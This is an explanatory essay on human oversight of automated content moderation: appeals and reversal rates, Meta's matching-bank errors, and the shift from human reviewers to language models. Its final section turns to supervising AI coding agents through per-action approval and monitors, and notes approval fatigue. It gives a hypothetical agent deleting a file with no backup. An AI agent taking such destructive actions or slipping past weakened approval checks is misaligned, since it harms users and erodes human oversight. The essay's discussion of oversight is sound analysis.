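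One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly in manual control, stalled the aircraft. The pilots made mistakes, but she argues that focusing on those mistakes draws attention away from how automation had reduced pilots' practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

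People who sign decisions can attract blame for a process that others designed. Each Cigna denial letter carried a medical director's name, and ProPublica named several directors and reported how many claims each had denied. The directors were doctors and could see how little they were reading, so they share responsibility with the executives who designed the list and the batch process.

Wagner thinks people with little control should not carry much liability, and he wants the legal rules for full automation to cover quasi-automation too. He points to EU aviation rules as a partial model. These call for a "just culture", in which front-line staff do not face punishment for actions that match their experience and training, but gross negligence and deliberate violations remain punishable. Investigators can then concentrate on fixing the system. If moderation worked this way and a reviewer with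 13 seconds per post wrongly removed one, the platform would first examine the time reviewers are given.

#### Other reasons to involve a person

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price offer a partial reply to Green in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They agree that adding a person often fails to correct errors, but they object to judging every human role by that standard. They distinguish nine roles:

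- correcting errors
- keeping the system working, or stopping it, in an emergency
- giving reasons for decisions
- protecting the dignity of the people affected
- taking responsibility
- standing in for human values or a legal requirement
- slowing the process down
- preserving human jobs
- helping users deal with the system

These roles need different conditions. Someone who explains a removal to a user needs to understand the reasons and have time to talk, but may not need the power to reverse it. Someone who must stop a faulty system needs a reliable alarm and the authority to shut the system down, and may never look at individual cases. Slowing a process down can be useful even if the reviewer usually agrees, because it limits how much damage a fault can do before someone notices, but a doctor signing 50 denials in ten seconds doesn't provide that delay.

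Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to state which role a person should fill and to regulate the human and the machine as one system. Stating the role would make nominal review harder to defend, because an organisation couldn't choose a more convenient purpose after the review had failed. Cigna's health plans, for example, promised that a doctor would decide medical necessity. If the named doctor had not made that decision, Cigna couldn't defend the review by saying that the name gave patients someone to hold responsible.

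## Can appeals correct a system that makes millions of mistakes?

When human review is missing or only nominal, an appeal may be the first time anyone looks properly at a case. Appeals rely on the people affected to find some of the errors. They know what they posted and why, and they have a reason to complain. Because they choose which cases to raise, they can also report mistakes the platform would never have thought to look for.

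Appeals work much better for wrongful removals than for missed violations. A platform notifies a user when it removes their post, but it notifies nobody when it misses a violation. Someone has to see the post, report it and then appeal if the platform rejects the report. Few people get that far. *Report Appeals*, published under the DSA by Tumblr's owner, Automattic, lists only 161 appeals against decisions on user reports. Automattic approved none, rejected two and classed the other 159 as invalid.

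Even the target of a threat may struggle to get a platform to act. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram user who posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta reviewed the posts together only after she complained to employees she knew, and the company identified the threats only after two complaints. The Board pointed out that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse.

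### A reversal rate is not an error rate

The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that are overturned. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. If 20% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, that makes 20,000 appeals. If 2% of the users whose posts were correctly removed appeal, that adds 18,000. Reviewers who decide every case correctly will reverse 20,000 of the 38,000 decisions, or 53%, even though only 10% of all the removals were wrong. The other 80,000 wrongful removals will remain in place because no one appealed them.

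In general,

reversal rate = (e × a) / (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

where e is the share of removals that were wrong, a is the share of wrongful removals that users appeal, and b is the share of correct removals that they appeal. The platform can count appeals and reversals, but these don't reveal e unless it also knows a and b. Small changes in who appeals can make the reversal rate very misleading, as these invented cases show:

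| | Wrongful removals | Share of these appealed | Share of correct removals appealed | Reversal rate | Wrongful removals left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 100,000 | 20% | 2% | 53% | 80,000 |
| Appealing becomes easier | 100,000 | 40% | 20% | 18% | 60,000 |
| Better software, fewer hopeless appeals | 10,000 | 20% | 0.2% | 50% | 8,000 |

Making appeals easier corrects twice as many mistakes, but it cuts the reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that are overturned, by about two-thirds. Better software prevents nine in ten wrongful removals but hardly changes the reversal rate.

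The reversal rate is also a poor measure of how accurately reviewers decide appeals. If reviewers in the first example got 10% of appeals wrong, they would reverse 18,000 wrongful removals and 1,800 correct ones. The reversal rate would be 52%, almost the same as before, although 3,800 users would get the wrong decision.

An appeal that only runs the same software again would normally reverse nothing, and a reversal rate of zero could look like proof of excellent moderation. During the war in Gaza, while Meta was using lower thresholds for removing content, its software removed a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital. According to the Oversight Board, Meta then rejected the user's appeal without human review, based on a classifier score.

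Correct reversals set a minimum for the number of mistakes. In the first example, they show that at least 2% of removals were wrong. The platform would need a random sample, like the ones Meta uses to measure precision, to learn that another 8% were wrong and that appeals had corrected only one wrongful removal in five.

### Making it harder to appeal

The appeal process affects who complains. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) tested this for four months in a Reddit community with over 29 million members, where volunteer moderators can ban users. When banned users appealed, the researchers randomly assigned them to either the usual process or a new one, in which they had to answer questions about their behaviour and the community's rules before a moderator saw their appeal.

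About 70% of the users in the second group gave up, so moderators saw only 30% of that group's appeals and fewer than 10% of its abusive ones. They still granted roughly as many appeals as in the other group. The share of reviewed appeals that succeeded must therefore have been roughly three times as high, although the original bans were no different.

The extra questions saved moderators a lot of work without obviously harming users with good cases. But similar totals don't prove that the same kinds of people succeeded, and some users with good cases may have given up. Reddit moderators also consider whether a banned user has reflected on their behaviour, so they may lift a ban to forgive the user rather than to correct a mistake. A platform that wants to find its errors should be more careful about discouraging appeals.

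Some extra questions in an appeal help reviewers without deterring users. On the Oversight Board's advice, Meta began letting users explain in an appeal why they had posted something, such as to raise awareness or as a joke. In February 2024, it received more than seven million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules, and eight in ten of the users chose to add this context. Of those, one in three said their post was a joke, and one in five said it was meant to raise awareness. These are the users' own explanations, but they contain information that a classifier may have missed.

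Choosing a label still doesn't let users explain their case. The European Commission preliminarily found that appeals on Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users provide explanations or supporting evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Someone whose joke depends on a local news story may need to explain that story to the reviewer.

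### Fifty million reversals

The DSA gives users in the EU the right to challenge moderation decisions. In the law's first two years, they appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

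Appeals probably corrected only a small share of the mistakes. Platforms make roughly 17 to 40 million moderation decisions a day in the EU, and users appealed only about 1% of them. If 10% of all decisions were wrong, which is close to Meta's estimate for its removals, appeals corrected 2% to 4% of the mistakes. If only 1% were wrong, appeals corrected 17% to 40%. These are only rough bounds, because Meta's estimate may not apply to other platforms or to milder measures such as demotion, but in either case most mistakes went uncorrected.

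### Taking a dispute outside the platform

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under Article 21 of the DSA. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, according to the Commission.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. It could accept about 12,400 of them, and had decided more than 10,200 by the end of March. Users pay nothing, and decisions took 65 days on average. The centre judges whether a platform followed its own rules, but its rulings are not binding.

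Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) highlights that the centre disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. In 72% of all its decisions, it ruled for the user by default because it never received the content. Including these defaults, users won 88% of the time. The 88% mostly measures how often platforms failed to supply material, and the 59% covers a small and unusual group of cases.

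| Type of dispute | Accepted disputes | Decided after reviewing content | Platform overturned in reviewed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

Users and organisations choose which disputes to submit, some of those fall outside the centre's scope, and platforms provide the content for only some of the rest. The 59% would be too low if a platform were slower to provide content when it expected to lose, and too high if the missing cases were mostly correct decisions.

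Campaign groups have a large effect on the figures for content left up. Three groups that work on hate speech (digiQ in Slovakia, the "NEVER AGAIN" Association in Poland and Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium) submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, nearly half the total. The centre sided with them 68% of the time. These groups know the languages and look for violations systematically, which partly makes up for ordinary appeals being poor at finding missed violations. In digiQ's cases, the centre found that 84% of the posts broke the platform's hate speech rules. That is strong evidence that platforms miss a lot of Slovak hate speech, but it doesn't show what share they miss.

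Platforms often don't act on appeals that users win. Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a handful of its 1,000 or so decisions for the three groups that platforms had carried out. Platforms rejected the others or did not respond. The Commission credits out-of-court bodies with "restoring content and accounts", but the centre says it still doesn't get consistent information about whether platforms follow its decisions. The number of overturned decisions therefore doesn't show how many mistakes platforms corrected.

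### The cartoon that stayed in the bank

Even when hundreds of appeals succeed, the cause of the mistakes may remain. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the national police crest. It showed three officers with batons beating and kicking a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later, when it had only three views and nobody had reported it.

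The software had matched the picture with an entry in one of Meta's lists of known material, which the company calls Media Matching Service banks. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains that a reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations. Meta required two reviewers to agree before adding anything to that bank, so either both made the same mistake or the safeguard failed. Meta then removed every identical image the software found.

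Users appealed 215 of these removals, and reviewers reversed 210. The cartoon stayed in the bank, so the software could keep removing new copies while reviewers restored old ones. The reversals had triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later nobody had reviewed the entry. Meta removed the cartoon from the bank only after the Oversight Board took up the case. The company then restored the remaining copies and cancelled the penalties users had received for posting them.

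The user whose case reached the Board was apparently one of the five who lost their appeals. Meta upheld the removal but changed the reason from its rule on dangerous organisations to its rule on inciting violence. Users who win an appeal have no reason to go to the Board, so if reviewers had also decided those five cases correctly, the entry might have stayed in the bank for much longer.

Meta barred the Board from publishing the number of removals, so the public doesn't know how many people the mistake affected. Meta argued that the number did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. If one in 20 affected users appealed, there were about 4,300 removals.

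Software could have caught this mistake long before the 210th reversal by pausing the entry after ten straight successful appeals. Such a rule would cause few false alarms. Even if 30% of appeals against a correctly banked image succeeded, the chance of ten independent appeals all succeeding would be 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million.

The Board asked Meta to recheck bank entries with many successful appeals, set time limits for removing mistakes from the banks and publish error rates for each policy. Meta said in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, that more teams would adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". If an item has a small number of successful appeals and a high enough ratio of successful to unsuccessful ones, this feature pauses enforcement against it so that people can review it again. Meta also said some established banks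 already identified items with many appeals within 48 hours.

Meta refused to publish the error rates, arguing that figures for a single component could mislead because a later step may correct its mistakes. This is a reasonable objection to using them to measure the whole system, but they would still help reveal faulty components. In the cartoon case, reviewers corrected 210 removals at a later step while the faulty component kept making the same mistake.

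### When the platform removes the person

Wrongly disabling an account harms the user more than wrongly removing a post, and it is harder to undo. Removed posts can lead to a ban, because Meta gives accounts strikes for many violations and disables accounts that collect too many strikes. A user who doesn't appeal a wrongful removal may therefore move closer to losing the account. Meta can also disable an account immediately for a single violation it considers severe enough.

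In June 2026, the Oversight Board decided its first case about a permanent ban, that of the Instagram user who had threatened the journalist. It agreed with the ban but criticised the way Meta handles disabled accounts. For example, Meta stated on one page that a 30-day restriction on creating content could follow five strikes, and on another that it could follow ten. On Instagram, Meta's only restriction between a warning and a permanent ban was a block on live broadcasting. Meta had blocked this account from broadcasting live ten times, although the violations were not in live broadcasts.

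MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* quotes Meta as promising to review the Board's recommendations, but the Board expressly made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. Instead, it set out principles for all social media companies:

- Publish clear rules on bans, including the number of strikes that leads to one.
- Tell users which rule they broke and what part automation played, and keep this information available after a ban.
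- Let users explain their appeal in writing, and give priority to human review in borderline cases.
- Share information with other companies about accounts that make credible threats of serious violence.
- Report how many accounts they disable and why, with breakdowns by region and language.

The Board added that an appeal is not effective if it puts the same decision through the same automated process again. More than 750 people had sent comments that met its terms. Many said Meta had given them no explanation or no way to appeal, and some said it had rejected their appeals within moments. People who feel wronged are more likely to comment, so the comments don't show how common wrongful bans are. But they are good evidence that many users can't tell whether a person has considered their case.

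The news site Infobae reports that Meta has said people will continue to make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. This could fit the commenters' experience if software rejects many appeals before they reach a person. Infobae also cites figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that documents online censorship. In the first half of 2026, the group recorded 296 incidents in which users reported appealing. It had evidence of a reply in only 98 of them, and it's unclear how many of those replies came from people.

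Users banned by Meta have few options outside the company. The Oversight Board cannot take their appeals under its current rules and decided the June case only because Meta referred it. Appeals Centre Europe accepted more than 4,600 disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts but received the content from Meta in fewer than 100. The centre normally asks for the last post that led to the ban, but it says platforms sometimes send information of little use instead, such as the user's profile text.

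### Is individual review "accountability theatre"?

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that regulators rely too much on individual appeals. She says they wrongly picture moderation as a series of court cases, in which someone applies a rule to a post and a higher authority corrects mistakes. This leads lawmakers to give users more and more rights to individual review. On a large platform, she says, the result is "accountability theatre rather than actual accountability".

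Douek describes moderation as a kind of mass administration. A company makes most of the important decisions before any particular post appears, when it designs its software and divides up its resources. She therefore wants regulators to oversee those choices continuously, through rules about a company's structure and procedures. For the cartoon, this would mean checking how images enter a matching bank and who has to respond to an alert, as well as whether one user got a picture back.

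Kate Klonick, another law professor, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) that Douek was attacking a straw man. She says that the "standard picture" Douek criticises rests on a selection of eight works, and that those works already describe moderation as a complex system. Klonick wrote one of them, so she was also defending her own research, but she gives specific examples. Douek cites a 2012 book by Rebecca MacKinnon for comparing Facebook's policy staff to lawmakers, judge, jury and police, but the same passage describes how the staff combined automated software with human review.

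Klonick's other objections matter more for the design of oversight. She argues that individual decisions are part of the moderation system, so nobody can understand the system while ignoring them. She also fears that presenting the two approaches as alternatives could undermine procedural rights that advocates have worked hard to win. She is wary of Douek's proposal for a new government agency because it would give the state influence over the least visible parts of online speech.

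Douek is right that appeals alone cannot control a system like this. The figures on who appeals support her, as does the fact that the cartoon stayed in the bank through 210 reversals. But the cartoon case also supports Klonick, because those individual appeals provided the evidence that the bank was wrong. In a passage Klonick quotes, Douek calls for reform to expand "beyond individual error correction", which doesn't require abolishing it. They therefore disagree less than the phrase "accountability theatre" suggests, except on how much power a regulator should have.

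#### What an average leaves out

Suppose a platform disables 1,000,000 accounts in three months and is right 99% of the time. 10,000 people would still lose their accounts by mistake. An audit of 1,000 randomly chosen bans would find about ten of these mistakes. The platform could use the audit to improve its software for future users, but the other 9,990 people would still have no account.

These people include small business owners who lose their livelihood and others who lose contact with friends and family, along with all their photos and past messages, as a member of the Oversight Board describes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. Many of the people who commented on the June case said Meta had banned them for posting child sexual exploitation material, which they denied posting. Someone falsely accused of that needs a chance to answer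 the accusation, even if the average error rate is low.

Giving every banned user who appeals a proper human review may be feasible. If half of the 10,000 wrongly banned users appealed, along with 10% of everyone else, there would be 104,000 appeals. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take about 120 people working full time for the three months, compared with the roughly 40,000 people in Meta's safety and security team.

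That would still leave 5,000 wrongly banned people who never appealed. The platform could help some of them by tracing each successful appeal to its cause, such as a bad entry in a matching bank, and reversing every other ban with the same cause.

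## What happened when platforms relied less on human reviewers?

Appeals, sampling audits and escalation all depend on people who can judge posts well. Since 2020, large platforms have shifted a lot of work between these people and software. We can compare results before and after three of these shifts: the pandemic in spring 2020, Meta's higher thresholds in January 2025, and its move to language models in 2025 and 2026. They are imperfect natural experiments, because no group of users kept the old system and other things changed at the same time.

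### Spring 2020: reviewers go home

When the pandemic left YouTube with far fewer reviewers, the company let its software remove more videos without human review, even though some would break no rule. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose this over limiting the software to what the remaining reviewers could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more violations up. YouTube accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety in particular, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

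YouTube removed about 11.4 million videos for all types of rule violations from April to June, according to International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos* (2020). That was more than double the previous quarter's total. Users appealed about 325,000 removals, and Search Engine Journal reports that YouTube reinstated roughly 160,000 videos. The share of appealed removals that YouTube reversed rose from 25% to 50%.

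Reversal rates depend on who appeals as well as on how many removals are wrong, so a doubled reversal rate doesn't mean that the error rate doubled. For every three appeals that failed, one succeeded before the change and three succeeded after it. If users were as willing to appeal as before, the ratio of wrongful to correct removals tripled, and an error rate of 5%, for example, would have become about 14%. But YouTube had also stopped issuing strikes for most videos removed without human review, which gave users less reason to appeal.

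In a normal quarter, YouTube's reviewers approve millions of videos that its software has flagged. Nobody outside the company knows how many videos the software removed that spring that reviewers would have approved. If the number was two million, appeals restored only 8% of them.

#### Where removals fell

Facebook also sent its reviewers home in March, but some of its removals fell. The table combines figures from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) with later ones from *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020) by Guy Rosen, then the company's vice president of integrity.

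| Items acted on, in millions | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 | 9.5 | 12.4 |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 0.8 | 3.3 | 6.5 |

In Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), Rosen gave two reasons why the first two rows depended so much on people. Reviewers could not look at very graphic material at home with their families around. Software also applies one reviewer's decision to many other posts, so one missing decision can mean many fewer removals.

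The Instagram figures are fairly good evidence that reviewers mattered, because removals fell when reviewers left and recovered as some came back. The software was also improving, so the recovery may not be entirely due to the reviewers. On Facebook itself, actions against suicide and self-injury content fell from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 (Gizmodo, 2020) to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. Reviewers were at work until March, so their absence can't explain most of that decline.

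Hate speech removals more than doubled on Facebook and stayed high over the summer. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Rosen (2020) attributed the rise largely to better detection software, which the company had been extending to more languages. More removals could also mean more mistakes, and Facebook had lost much of its ability to check for them. It often couldn't offer appeals, and although users could still register disagreement, staff looked at these responses in aggregate to find possible problems. Facebook also acknowledged in the report that it couldn't calculate the prevalence of violent content or adult nudity because it had prioritized removing harmful posts.

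YouTube brought human moderators back later that year. According to YouGov, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said computers lacked people's ability to understand cultural context and nuance. But across the industry, automation stayed above its earlier level. EFF warned in 2020 that emergency measures often outlast the emergency, and EFF (2026) describes automated moderation as a permanent part of how platforms work.

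### January 2025: Meta holds its software back

Meta moved its thresholds in the opposite direction from YouTube's 2020 change. Reviewers kept their role, and Meta required several layers of review before removing some posts. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes while it worked on them, and relied more on user reports for less severe violations. The episode therefore shows what happens when software acts less often and users have to find more of the violations.

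Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024. It estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes, excluding its actions against large spam attacks. By the end of March 2025, it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States, and it later reported a cut of more than 75%.

Total removals also fell. On Facebook, spam removals dropped from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025, and removals for hateful conduct fell to 3.4 million, the lowest number since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). Spam removals also depend on how much spammers post, so Meta's change may not account for all of the drop in spam removals.

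In the third quarter of 2025, about one removal in ten worldwide was still a mistake, at the low end of the December estimate. Some of Meta's progress probably came from better decisions, but these figures suggest that much of it came from fewer removals.

#### What users saw instead

In each of its reports since the change, Meta described prevalence as broadly stable with a few exceptions, which always included violent and graphic content on Facebook.

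| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training, which affected labels |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

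Measured prevalence tripled in 18 months. Because the labelling changed, it is impossible to say how much of this increase was real, and wars or attacks can increase the amount of violent footage whatever a platform does. But Meta also reported an increase between April and June 2025 and attributed it to its changes to reduce mistakes. It then took steps to limit the effect, such as improving its enforcement guidance. So the trade-off between the two kinds of error appeared in practice. Even the first rise, of 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points, means 200,000 to 300,000 more views of violent content per billion.

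For hate speech, the comparison is much weaker because Meta rewrote the rules in the same month. Fortune (2025) reported, for example, that users may now call gay people mentally ill. The digital rights group SMEX (2025) objected that Meta's first-quarter figures probably did not reflect what was happening on its services, because the changes affected how Meta assessed violations. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 views were of hate speech under the old rules, and the new rules allow 30 of them. Prevalence falls from 0.10% to 0.07% although users see the same posts. If another 30 views per 100,000 then broke the new rules, prevalence would return to 0.10% and Meta would report no change.

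A survey of users avoids this problem by using its own definition, which covers direct attacks on people because of a protected characteristic. 404 Media reported that 66% of respondents had witnessed such content and that one in six had been the target of gender-based or sexual violence on Meta's platforms. The questions covered the period since January 2025, so the answers can't show whether abuse had increased. They do suggest that many people can encounter abuse even when its prevalence is a fraction of a percent.

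### 2025 and 2026: language models take over reviews

At the start of 2025, Meta began using large language models to remove posts from the human review queue if the models classified them with high confidence as breaking no rule. This left reviewers more time for likely violations. By December, Meta was planning to reduce human review over the next few years in areas that software could handle.

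In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would also reduce its reliance on outside vendors, which employ many of its reviewers. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of these vendors. In early tests, one AI system caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes, and another found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught.

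Meta said in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it would switch to "AI-first enforcement" only when the technology had consistently outperformed existing systems in all its tests. People would still make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts and on reports to law enforcement.

The *Financial Times* reported that language models had already replaced about half of human review requests at Meta, and that the company planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* relays the report and dates the replacement of the first half to 2025. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) gives the target year as 2026. Sources told the *Financial Times* that the change would save billions of dollars, but Meta denied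 that cost was the reason. Some employees thought the rollout was too fast and the performance measures inadequate. Meta disputed both criticisms.

#### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

Meta's main evidence is that its models make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 correctly and 100 wrongly. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the models would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly, raising precision from 90% to about 92%. That would be a real improvement, with fewer missed violations and fewer wrongful removals, though most of the wrongful removals would remain.

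Infobae points out that the figures come from internal tests that have not been independently verified, and that there is no published account of what counted as a mistake or which languages the tests covered. The languages matter because an average can hide worse results in some of them. Suppose reviewers are equally accurate in every language, and the models make 20% fewer mistakes than reviewers in languages that account for 90% of cases but 50% more in the rest. The models would make 13% fewer mistakes overall, but users of the remaining languages would be worse off.

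In a *Guardian* article published on 25 November 2026, Meta employees described problems of this kind. Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that they said the systems often misunderstood nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. They described "skeleton teams", although summaries of the article differ on whether the worst-hit teams kept a third or half of their staff. One employee had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and discovered they no longer existed. Another said that even users who knew someone at Meta now struggled to reach a person who could help with a complicated case.

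These accounts are anonymous and come from people whose colleagues had lost their jobs, so they can't establish how common the mistakes were. Meta's average precision was still above 90% on both services at the end of June 2026, which is evidence against a general collapse by then. The employees' accounts and Meta's figures could both be right if the models do well on ordinary posts in widely used languages and badly on the cases the employees saw.

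#### More reported takedowns

Repro Uncensored, which documents online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries in the first half of 2026. Infobae reports that 514 were on Meta's platforms. The group had counted 210 on those platforms in 2025 and 81 in 2024, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The monthly rate on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026 was therefore nearly five times that of 2025.

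The earlier figures covered account removals and severe restrictions affecting groups concerned with gender, health and justice, such as abortion providers and queer organisations. The count doesn't show that each removal was a mistake or that AI caused it. The organisation compiling it will also hear of more cases as it becomes better known. The increase is still a good reason to audit a random sample of the removals affecting these groups.

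#### What TikTok's figures add

TikTok has also moved work from people to AI. In July 2026 it revealed plans to cut 300 jobs, which RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) describes as part of a wider replacement of moderators with AI. TikTok's published figures don't allow a clear before-and-after comparison. Automated systems made 91% of its video removals worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 (calculated from Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*) and 87% in the fourth. In the EU, the automated share hardly changed between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

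TikTok reinstated almost 9 million videos in the third quarter of 2025, equal to 4.4% of those it removed. Finding out whether automation made more mistakes than reviewers would require judging the videos each removed by the same standard and reporting the results separately.

### If the models are better, should they replace people?

Meta cites several advantages of its new systems besides accuracy. It says they work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. They can also connect details that look harmless separately, such as a login from a new place followed by a changed password. They can take over repetitive reviews of graphic material, which nobody should have to watch all day if software can judge it equally well.

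EFF accepts this last benefit, but adds that the people who train AI face similar material. RMIT's article describes a man who tested the safety of Meta's AI and said he had spent days on end pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile. Automation may still reduce the total harm, since a model can reuse what it learns from one person's work, but it shifts some of that harm to a different group of workers.

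EFF recommends that automation help human moderators instead of replacing them. Software can flag and rank posts, while people interpret context and handle sensitive cases. EFF also wants people to decide appeals, and companies to audit their systems for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data. It considers it an open question whether models could become more accurate.

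The first recommendation is hard to apply to every post at current volumes. The front-line reviewers that models replace also had little time and no power to make exceptions, so requiring a person at that stage may preserve a fairly weak form of review. EFF's case for human review is stronger for appeals, where users can supply context that the model lacked. Meta's plans partly match EFF's position. A Meta spokesperson told the Irish Examiner (*AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online*) that people would always help review the most severe areas that involve reports to law enforcement. Those include child safety and suicide, the categories in which Instagram's removals fell sharply in 2020.

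Gillespie (2020), in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, doubts that platforms should automate moderation even if they could do it effectively. He observes that companies justify automation by the enormous size of their platforms, which makes AI seem desirable and even inevitable. But size is partly a business decision. A company could delay entering a market until it had enough reviewers who understood the language, or limit how far posts spread before anyone checked them. This argument is more persuasive for future growth than for services that already have billions of users, because users would see far more abuse if those services stopped automated removal while they hired people.

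### Who decides whether the model is right?

Someone has to decide what counts as a mistake before anyone can claim that models make fewer mistakes than people. Meta compares its models' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment, and people label the samples behind its precision figures. If Meta loses too many of these people, it can't tell whether a model is still working well.

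As a model becomes more accurate, measuring its accuracy requires more accurate judges. Suppose human labellers are wrong in 5% of cases, the model is wrong in 4%, and their mistakes are independent. The labellers and the model will disagree in 8.6% of cases. If Meta treats the labels as correct, it will put the model's error rate at 8.6%, more than twice the true figure, and conclude that people are better. To discover that the model is more accurate, Meta needs judges who are clearly better than ordinary reviewers, with more time and better knowledge of the context.

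Models also depend on people for training. According to heise online, Meta's models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Those decisions include mistakes, so a model can process a language and still learn the wrong answers. The mistakes are probably worst where companies employed few people who knew the language. EFF cites research by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, which found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili for this reason.

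Old decisions become less useful as slang and rules change. If models handle 90% of review requests, people will produce new labels mainly for the other 10%. If the models also choose which cases people see, the selective labels problem returns, and the models' confident mistakes will rarely reach a person. Random samples would help, but Meta now uses AI to label some of those too. In 2020, Facebook's report was missing two prevalence figures because of a shortage of reviewers, and readers could see the gap. With AI labels, Meta could publish every figure on time even if too few people remained to check them.

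Estimating precision in 50 languages would require many human judges, though each would have little judging to do. If three people judged each of the roughly 7,000 posts needed across all the languages, the task would take about 160 days of work, less than three full-time jobs over a quarter. But each language needs three qualified people, so if each person covers only one language, the platform needs 150 people for about a day each. They would need other work at the company for the rest of the quarter, and until now that work has been reviewing posts.

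## How do people oversee AI agents today?

Software companies have a similar shortage of human reviewers, because AI agents now write code faster than people can check it. Much of the public data on how people supervise agents comes from one product, Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, which also develops the Claude models.

An agent works in a loop. Suppose a programmer asks one to fix a faulty login page. The model chooses an action, such as searching the code for the word "login". Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then chooses another action, such as opening a file, changing a line or running a test. The loop continues until the model outputs a question or a message that the task is finished, or until it is interrupted. The programmer gives one instruction and sees one result, but the agent may have taken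 60 actions in between, all harmless except one that deleted a file with no backup.

In early 2026, Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). But the longest 0.1% of runs grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Anthropic also examined about a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude itself estimated which actions were irreversible, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from checking those estimates against the underlying records.

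People can approve each of an agent's actions in advance or review its finished work. They can also rely on a monitor, an automated system that watches the agent's actions and flags some for human attention. Outside evaluators can test whether these arrangements work.

### Approving each action

Claude Code originally asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting some tasks.

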